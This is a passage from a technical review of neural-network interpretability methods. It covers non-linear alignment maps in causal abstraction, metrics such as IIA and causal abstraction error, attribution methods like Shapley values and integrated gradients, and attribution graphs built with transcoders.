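$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big((I - M)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) + M\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

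Here $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the copied coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this is the swap used in DAS. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible $\varphi$ and assume the following:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. For every layer and every answer, some state makes the later layers give that answer without a tie.
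4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability one if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail when the last layer is too narrow to make every token the top answer, though this seems to be rare in practice.

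The two-neuron network that reports whether $p$ and $q$ are both true shows why the theorem holds. It answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Another algorithm for the same task first computes a variable $v$, which is 1 if $p$ and $q$ differ, and then answers "true" if $q$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. If the base is $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and the source is $p = 0$, $q = 0$, giving $v$ its source value should change the answer to "true". No linear swap makes the network do this. Copying the whole state gives the source's answer, "false", and a swap along the best single direction raises $h_1 + h_2$ only from 0.60 to about 1.01, still below 1.8.

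A lookup table does achieve it. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be four different numbers, one for each input, and let $\varphi$ turn the natural state of each input into its number written twice, such as $(a, a)$. The first coordinate will stand for $v$ and the second for $q$. Swapping the first coordinate from source $a$ to base $b$ gives $(a, b)$, a pair that no input produces. We are therefore free to choose which state $\varphi^{-1}$ returns for it, and we choose one from which the network gives the predicted answer. One way to fill in the table is this, with each input written as $pq$:

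| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 01 | (−2, 0) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−3, 0) | (−4, 0) |
| 10 | (−5, 0) | (−6, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (−7, 0) |
| 11 | (−8, 0) | (3, 3) | (−9, 0) | (0.60, 1.28) |

The diagonal contains the four natural states, which have to stay as they are. Elsewhere, the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8 in exactly the three cells where the algorithm predicts "true". IIA is 100%, but the network has performed none of the algorithm's computation. We combined $v$ with $q$ ourselves when we filled in the table, and the network only reads out the answer we chose.

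The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. The inputs can be numbered, and there are more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate can identify the entire input. The mixed combinations that swaps create can be numbered too. If a state gives some answer without a tie, all states close enough to it give the same answer, so every answer has more spare states than there are combinations to place. Each combination can therefore have its own spare state that gives the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues repeat this layer by layer, using the spare neuron to carry forward the values of earlier variables.

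### Fitting untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but gradient descent may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best groups of them. The linear map is a rotation or reflection, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which splits a vector into halves and alternately adds a learned function of each half to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order recovers the original vector.

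They first returned to the equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, IIA for the equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. This removed the evidence from the linear maps that might have led a researcher to conclude that the network keeps these decisions in its early layers.

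The hypothesis that the network stores only the identity of the first object scored near chance (50%) with every map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same state among 1.28 million, which suggests that the states still contained the identity. But in the third layer, the smallest distance between states was about 45 times smaller for inputs that agreed on both equality variables than for inputs that disagreed. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored above 99% on those examples, while one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55% even on its training data. The reversible network used as the map was probably too small to learn such an intricate function. Even a flexible map can therefore fail to fit a hypothesis in practice, but the failure depends on the size of the map as well as on the network under study.

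Untrained networks are a harsher test because they have learned no mechanism. On the equality task, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer of a randomly initialised network.

The language-model experiment used indirect object identification, the task with two-name sentences that Makelov and colleagues used in their GPT-2 experiments. The hypothesised variable records whether the two names, including the one to be filled in, come in the same order both times or are reversed the second time. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and swapped parts of the state at the middle layer. Only the two largest models learn the task, but with a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for the untrained versions of all four.

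An untrained model violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. The model can still score 100% because IIA counts only the answers after swaps. The map has to leave unswapped states unchanged, which preserves any wrong answers the model gives on them, but it can send a swapped state anywhere.

The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training seems to have made the variable easier to reach with simple maps, which could be seen only by comparing IIA across levels of map complexity.

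### The dilemma and its history

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network really uses. Linear maps can handle days of the week arranged on a circle, because the circle lies in a plane and a swap can replace the whole plane. A position stored as a distance from a centre is harder, since no subspace contains the distance alone. But researchers who allow any map can find whatever they hypothesised. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

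A similar dispute arose earlier over probes. A powerful enough classifier can compute a sentence's grammar from the words alone, so its success on a network's states doesn't show that the network computed it. Researchers proposed checking whether the probe could also learn arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how compactly it describes the labels. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled the dispute. Fitting an alignment map brings the same problem to interventions, which had seemed to avoid it because they change what the network does. The map is also a learned function, and may itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

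*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a more general form of the problem. In the paper's dialogue, Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that fixes $B$ at 5, but $A$ changes too. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on $A$ and asks him to keep trying until the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as the intended intervention only when it has the effects that the model predicts, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations is valid, and no experiment can refute it.

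Alignment search is close to Sofia's procedure. Its training objective selects the edit that counts as "setting $v$" by rewarding edits that produce the answer predicted for setting $v$. The prediction becomes risky only when the experimenter fixes the edit and then tests it on something not used to select it.

### Constraining the map

The simplest remedy is to limit the complexity of the maps. Linear maps cannot implement the lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues say the problem they identified doesn't arise with linear maps. But this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and the experiment then cannot test that assumption. Linear maps are also not entirely reliable, since on the name task they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Reporting the score for several levels of complexity is more informative than choosing one. Sutter and colleagues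 say the close match between linear maps and the Pythia model's own progress inclines them to think the representations are linear in that case, but they admit they can't justify the inference formally.

Testing a map on held-out data is useful only if those data differ from the training data in a relevant way. The maps for untrained Pythia models worked on new sentences, but those sentences used names from the same pool as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sets, IIA on the test set was low. The order of the names should have the same effect whichever names are used, so the low IIA suggests that the maps depended on particular names. The Alpaca rotations that transferred to new price bounds passed a comparable test. An existence theorem does not undermine such evidence, because its map is fitted to a complete list of inputs and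 need not follow any pattern that extends to others.

Baselines measure how much of a score the method produces by itself. The baseline used for Alpaca, swapping a random subspace, doesn't measure how much training the map can add to the score. Measuring that requires training the same kind of map on a network with random weights. On the name task this baseline is 100%, so a perfect score for the trained model with the same map is no evidence of a mechanism.

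Subtracting the baseline from the score would be too simple, because a trained network may be harder to fit than an untrained one. A random network tends to keep all inputs apart, whereas training can push together inputs that need the same answer, as it did in the equality network. For example, the non-linear map aligned with the two smallest Pythia models less well after training than before it.

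A map can also be tested on outputs it was not fitted to. Suppose a later part of the two-neuron network also outputs $p$. With base 00 and source 10, the swapped state should have $v = 1$ and $q = 0$, which implies $p = 1$. But the table returns (−5, 0), which is −4.7 along the direction for $p$, a meaningless value, even though the map gives the right answer on the task it was fitted to.

### Testing the tests

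IIA makes no such check because it uses only the final answer. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission. They collected ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known, including a gas of particles, the 6502 processor and a transformer compiled from a program. They then deliberately broke the explanations and tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the broken ones from the valid ones.

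Metrics based on observed outputs, decodable information or sensitivity to inputs were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but their results differed in six further experiments. Each experiment had one planted fault that either did not show in ordinary behavior or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected two of the six faults.

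Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error (CAE). In the notation used earlier for abstraction, it is the average distance between the two sides of the rule:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\big(H_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x)),\ \tau(N_I(x))\big)\right].$$

CAE averages the distance over sampled interventions, including interventions on several variables at once. The distance can cover intermediate variables as well as the answer. Some interventions also put random noise into parts of the low-level system that the explanation leaves out. The explanation implies that those parts are irrelevant, so if it is right, the noise should change nothing. CAE detected all six faults with the noise and four without it.

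Thirty interventions were enough for most of the systems. Rare errors take longer to find, because the number of interventions needed is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the share of cases in which the explanation is wrong. In one experiment, the noise also made the valid explanation look worse, apparently by pushing the system into states it doesn't normally reach.

These results are good evidence against relying on IIA alone, but Méloux and colleagues built the correct alignment maps by hand. They acknowledge that CAE evaluates a given map and does not stop anyone from making the map complex enough to pass. For example, the lookup table's two coordinates stand for $v$ and $q$, so the explanation leaves out nothing to which noise could be added.

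### Several accounts of one network

A more carefully built table would also pass the check on $p$. For base 00 and source 10, it could return a state very close to (0.94, 0.34), the natural state of the input with $v = 1$ and $q = 0$. The reading for $p$ would then be almost exactly 1, as it should be. If we fill in every cell this way, later layers process each swapped state as they would an ordinary one. Keeping swaps close to natural states, which looked like a safeguard earlier, therefore does not guard against this table.

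At this point the account in terms of $v$ is no longer obviously false, because the four states can be described by $p$ and $q$ or by $v$ and $q$, and either pair determines the other. The reason to favour $p$ and $q$ is that both correspond to directions, while $v$ does not. Sutter and colleagues report a separate 2025 result, by Maxime Méloux and others, that several algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of it.

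In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study how much of an account survives such changes of description. They start from a representation already divided into blocks of coordinates, with one high-level concept computed from each block. Training often determines the blocks but not the coordinates within them, so two models may represent the same concept by different numbers.

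One example is the change from $p$ and $q$ to $v$ and $q$. Setting $p$ to 0 means writing a constant into one part in the old description, but in the new one it means copying the current value of $q$ into $v$, since $v$ equals $q$ whenever $p$ is 0. The predictions still agree, but intervening on one concept no longer means intervening on one part.

They prove that every account built on the blocks keeps its meaning if a change rearranges coordinates reversibly within each block and then at most moves coordinates to new positions, provided that we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. They also prove that any other reversible change spoils at least one account, though a particular one may survive. For instance, suppose a concept is whether two on-off coordinates differ. If we flip both whenever a coordinate from another block is on, this mixes the blocks but doesn't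 affect the concept.

An experimenter should therefore intervene on whole blocks and attach no importance to single coordinates inside them. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated this with small autoencoders trained on artificial data generated by two pairs of factors. They edited a concept in one autoencoder, then translated the edit and applied it to four others, the only ones out of ten that reconstructed the data well enough to be included. In all four, the edited outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 for the original. The conditions were favourable, since the architecture matched the process that generated the data and the researchers could use labelled examples to identify which block held which concept.

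This theorem is compatible with that of Sutter and colleagues, because Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and a correct account as given. The freedom of an unrestricted map lies in the earlier step of choosing the blocks.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to recover the high-level variables from the low-level system without an expert's hypothesis. They assume that the many causal links between low-level variables all pass through a few hidden factors, so variable $i$ affects variable $j$ exactly when some factor receives input from $i$ and sends output to $j$. Usually more than one set of factors can produce the same pattern of links. To exclude the alternatives, Saulus and colleagues add an anchor assumption: each factor has at least one low-level variable that influences only that factor, and at least one that is influenced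 only by that factor. If these variables exist, the recovered factors are unique apart from relabelling, even if nobody knows which variables they are.

An anchor is similar to a local code for its factor. Other variables may take part in several factors, so the assumption allows a good deal of distribution. But in a layer where every neuron takes part in many patterns, possibly no neuron qualifies as an anchor. The guarantee would then apply only after someone had found better coordinates.

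### Unique recovery and causal use

Results of this kind and interchange interventions answer different questions. According to *Position*, identifiability concerns what the evidence can determine, not which entities exist. Any body of evidence leaves a class of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart, and a quantity is identifiable if it is the same under every hypothesis in that class. For example, two iron filings can look and weigh the same when only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to reveal the difference. Researchers can shrink the class by finding new ways to interact with the network.

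A feature can be uniquely recoverable even if the network doesn't use it. Two methods may be guaranteed to find the same block in a layer, but later layers may not use that block. Conversely, edits can succeed without singling out one set of variables. In the two-neuron network, edits to $p$ change the answer as predicted, and so do edits to $v$ through the careful table.

Sparse shift autoencoders, a method discussed in *Position*, illustrate how the two questions are related in practice. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts and, under their assumptions, recover the concepts that varied, up to order and scale. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, they cannot recover sentiment separately. An edit along the recovered direction might still reliably change the network's output. To separate the effects of sentiment and topic, researchers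 would need texts in which one changes without the other.

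## How is influence divided among parts and traced between them?

Even when experimenters can change sentiment without changing topic, they may be unable to say how much each contributes to an answer. The effect of changing one part of a network often depends on the other parts, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the joint effect.

### Either part, or both

Let $A$ and $B$ be two parts that are either on (1) or off (0), and suppose both are on. If the output is $\max(A, B)$, it stays at 1 when either part is removed and drops to 0 only when both are. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. If the output is $A \times B$, removing either part drops it to 0. An experimenter who removes one part at a time would therefore credit each part with 0 in the max network and with 1 in the product network. These shares add up to 0 in the max network and 2 in the product network,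 although the effect to be divided is 1 in both.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, gives shares that always add up to the total. We switch the parts on one after another, credit each with the change it makes when it joins, and average over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are on, the share of part $i$ among $n$ parts is

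$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the max network, whichever part joins first makes the whole difference. In the product network, it is whichever joins last. Each part gets 1/2 either way, so the shares no longer tell us whether one part would have been enough or both were necessary. For that we need a separate interaction term,

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

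which is −1 in the max network and +1 in the product network.

Now suppose the network keeps $A$ in two redundant copies and computes $\max(A_1, A_2, B)$. Its output is the same as before for every value of $A$ and $B$, but it now has three interchangeable parts with a share of 1/3 each, so the total share of $A$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the product network, the same split lowers the share of $A$. If either copy of $A$ is enough but $B$ is still necessary, $B$ completes the set in four of the six possible orders, so the total share of $A$ falls to 1/3.

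We could get back to 1/2 by treating the two copies as one part, but we would have to know that they are copies before calculating anything. A part's share of influence therefore depends on how finely we divide the network, and it means little without a list of the parts.

None of this happens if the output is a weighted sum. In $3A + 2B$, part $A$ contributes 3 whether or not $B$ is on, and if $A$ is split into pieces, their contributions still add up to 3. Much of the work on tracing influence through language models consists of making a network behave like a sum.

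### Four ways to compute a share

Ablation takes one run of the network for each part. Gradients are much cheaper, because one backward pass gives the rate at which the output $y$ changes with every activation $h_j$. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the activation and some baseline value $h'_j$, such as zero or its value on another input, gives an estimate of each neuron's contribution:

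$$(h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

The estimate relies on the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients average it along a straight line from the baseline state to the actual one:

$$(h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

These contributions add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. To compare the methods on the two small networks, we can write the max network as $A + B - AB$. This equals $\max(A, B)$ when each part is either on or off, and it has a gradient everywhere.

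| Method | Share of each part if either is enough | Share of each part if both are necessary | Cost for $n$ parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 1 | $n + 1$ runs |
| Gradient times change | 0 | 1 | One run and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | 1/2 | 1/2 | $m$ runs and $m$ backward passes |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | $2^n$ runs |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose the output is $\max(A, B)$, with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.9$. $A is larger than $B$ all along the straight line from zero to this state, so integrated gradients assign $A$ the whole effect. The Shapley shares are 0.55 for $A$ and 0.45 for $B$, because $B$ alone would have produced almost the same output. Neither answer is a mistake, since the two methods average over different hypothetical states.

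Computing an exact Shapley value is infeasible for a layer with thousands of neurons, but one can estimate it from a sample of orderings of the neurons. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) timed the gradient methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier. For 50,000 images and 16 layers, integrated gradients with ten steps took 4.1 hours, and a variant of gradient times activation took 1.3 hours. On a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds per input and the variant took about 0.7 seconds.

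### Networks that work without some of their parts

Overdetermination is common in trained networks. When Melander and colleagues removed a feedforward or attention layer from one of the twelve blocks of a vision transformer, performance fell by only about 10%. They attribute this to the residual stream, which bypasses the missing layer.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the neurons in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 groups, by how selective they were for a class of images and how active they were in general, and then ablated the groups. Probes identified the class best from the most selective groups, but ablating most of those groups did little harm. The damage was usually greatest for the group that was both highly selective and highly active. The damage also varied a lot. In one layer of AlexNet, ablating this group pushed "bookcase"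 down by nearly 300 places in the ranking of possible classes, whereas no ablation pushed "junco" down by more than 60.

Ablating neurons may have little effect because the network doesn't use them, because other neurons were already doing the same job, or because other parts change what they do in response to the damage. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names found backup attention heads that contribute little until the heads that normally copy the name are ablated. In such cases, ablation measures how the damaged network behaves, which differs from what the ablated part contributed in the intact one. Experimenters can check for compensation by repeating the ablation with the remaining parts held at their original values.

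### Finding groups that act together

If single neurons are often dispensable, it makes sense to look for groups. Melander and colleagues propose contribution decomposition (CODEC), which applies a sparse autoencoder to neurons' contributions instead of their activations. For each image, they use integrated gradients to compute how much every neuron contributed to the score of the top class. They then add up the contributions within each channel, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each image's positive contributions from a few "modes", each a group of channels that tend to raise the score together. The standard setup has three times as many modes as channels.

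Melander and colleagues tested the modes by choosing those that correlated best with a class and ablating the channels with the largest weights in them. For the class "black widow", ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required ablating fewer channels when the modes were learned from contributions rather than activations. In the deeper half of the vision transformer, ablating the dimensions that were most prominent in a class's activation mode reduced accuracy on other classes more than on that class, so a neuron can evidently be very active on pictures of an object and still make the network less likely to name it.

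The ablations are better causal evidence than the contributions, which are calculated from gradients along a path of artificial states. For that reason, Melander and colleagues go too far in calling a contribution a direct causal measure. The modes also ignore negative contributions. For language models, the researchers have measured only how long the contributions take to compute.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, look for a small group of neurons that can make a language model perform a task. They compare prompts that contain ten worked examples of the task with prompts that contain none. The method has three steps:

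1. For each neuron in the outputs of the attention heads, compute the average difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt. Multiply it by a gradient, modified to make it less erratic, to estimate the effect of adding this difference.
2. Select the $n$ neurons with the largest estimated effects.
3. Add the differences to these neurons while the model reads a prompt without examples. Adjust which neurons to change and how strongly, with at most $n$ neurons at a time, so as to make the correct answer more probable.

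The third step matters because the estimates treat each neuron separately. When Llama-3.2-3B translated from English to French, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates made the correct word less likely. The best setting for a pair of neurons also required a different strength for each. Ernst and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list. With 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, average accuracy was 86 to 98%, depending on the model and the type of task. It was 53 to 74% without the third step and 1 to 28% without any intervention.

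These results show that a few neurons are enough to trigger a task. But as with DAS, the search selects for any large effect, so the model may not rely on the same neurons when it reads ten examples. With 64 or more neurons, groups confined to a single layer also worked, so different groups can be effective. In another experiment, which steered Gemma-2-9B towards 150 different concepts, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the selected groups. These neurons probably help express concepts in general, so it would be wrong to credit them with any particular concept.

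### Building an attribution graph

A list of influential parts leaves out how they influence each other. An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. They are difficult to trace through feedforward blocks because an interpretable direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a block's output from its input, so a transcoder can replace the block.

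Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's feedforward block and all later ones. They build a graph as follows:

1. **Replace the feedforward blocks.** Train the transcoder on the states of the language model, and put its latents in place of the blocks' neurons.
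2. **Correct the errors and freeze the rest.** Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token, add whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as an "error node". Fix the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization at the values they had in this run.
3. **Compute the edges.** Calculate how much each active latent, input token and error node adds to the input of each later latent and to the scores of the likely next tokens.
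4. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether direct or through other nodes.
5. **Group and test.** Combine latents with similar roles by hand, change their activations in the original model, and compare the results with the graph.

The second step leaves the latents' thresholds as the only nonlinear functions, so the input to each latent is a plain sum. For a source latent $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target latent $t$, the edge is

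$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{T}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t.$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J_\ell$ describes how the frozen network carries the first to the second. The edges into $t$ add up to its input, which divides the input unambiguously. But the opening problem returns if $t$ has a threshold. Suppose $t$ receives 1.5 from each of two latents. With a threshold of 1, it stays active when either is missing, but with a threshold of 2, it needs both. The edges are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires intervening or checking the threshold.

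For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to one. If $M$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence through paths of every length is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behavior. Ablating latents one at a time would be a poor guide to which nodes to prune. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most latents of a cross-layer transcoder have no measurable effect when ablated alone; on average, only about 185 in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B did.

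One published graph shows how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents respond to the final digits and lead to latents for "the sum ends in 5", while others track the approximate size of the numbers. The two paths meet in latents for 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same pattern, reversing the latents for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The separation of the two paths is well supported, but the graph does not predict exact answers after an intervention.

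### What the graphs leave out

The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Without them, and with nothing frozen, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's next token on about half of a set of prompts. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there. For one garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show what had led the model to refuse.

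Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from non-error nodes. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

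These scores can be misleadingly high. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a design that shares a fixed budget of active latents among all the layers. Over 100 prompts, it had the highest scores of four designs, but it beat a version with a separate budget for each layer by only 0.04 for replacement and 0.008 for completeness. The design with the second-highest replacement score had the worst reconstruction of the four, and it used 452 active latents per token instead of 360, which gave influence more paths around the error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related problem with earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders. Those that researchers interpreted recovered only 0.21 of the behavior on a scale where the full model scores 1, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

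Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise omits how the model recognised the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues admit that such graphs are sometimes "essentially useless".

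A 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, introduced a way to break down attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability tools, offers graphs that include this breakdown. Changing the model can also make attribution easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2 trained to attend to fewer tokens needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads to account for 90% of an average edge. However, the resulting graph explains the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

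Graphs normally show only active latents, so they also miss causes that work by keeping other latents inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for well-known people suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to include the suppressed latents, and so must already suspect that they matter.

The most basic worry is that the transcoder may compute the right outputs in a different way from the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer that write to all later ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model passes the information along step by step, the graph shows the wrong route.

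Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. For pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent. A strong edge is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but the experiment is still needed. The published tests were also easier to pass than they could have been, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They held attention fixed in these tests too.

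Despite these limits, the method has spread quickly. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that processes images and text.

### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder is only an approximation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid them by tracing influence between the model's own neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons in two ways. First, researchers had usually used the coordinates of a feedforward block's output, where the axes have no special status, instead of the block's hidden neurons. Using the hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had relied on integrated gradients, which are noisy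 in deep networks.

Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on that input, and then multiplies the gradient by the activation. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient. In the product network, this gives each part 1/2 instead of 1, so the shares add up correctly. RelP needs only one backward pass.

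They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The measure $m$ was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb form. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set all other neurons to their average values and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every neuron has its average value. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and measuring how much of the behavior remained. Redundancy makes the reverse test necessary. In the max network, a circuit containing only $A$ is perfectly faithful, but ablating it leaves the output unchanged because $B$ is still there. With about 200 neurons, the circuits came close to a perfect result on both tests, as good as circuits of similar size built from sparse autoencoders.

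Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, although the groups were selected by hand and left out most of the circuit's neurons.

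Sparsified MLPs and transcoders overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many latents that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like latents accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also accounted for nearly all of the similarity in how the transcoder's and the original block's outputs respond to small changes in input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the neuron-like latents alone each scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron-like latents involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

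Part of what a transcoder reconstructs may have little to do with how the model behaves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and trained a small linear correction. The result matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is more tentative. In two small models, the latents that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least, which is consistent with these long-range connections not being present in the model itself.

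Neurons are not always better parts than transcoder latents. Graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from one of the two main families of transcoders. The comparison also favours neurons because it considers only their strongest activations, and neurons often activate weakly on unrelated things. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was usually specific to the phrase, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma-3-4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer. The transcoder had latents that each combined two to four neurons and responded only to red, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such combinations.

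## Which methods reveal relations between distributed parts?

Even a complete list of a state's features can leave out part of what the network represents. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the features red, blue, square and circle, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If a network's state were just the sum of four directions, one for each feature, both pictures would produce the same state, so no later layer could compute from it which colour went with which shape.

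In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) treat the problem of relating distributed parts as one form of the binding problem, which is how a network can combine information spread across it into separate objects. Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple version in 1961. A list of features lacks relational content, which is what a representation conveys through its relations to other representations, such as which property belongs to which object.

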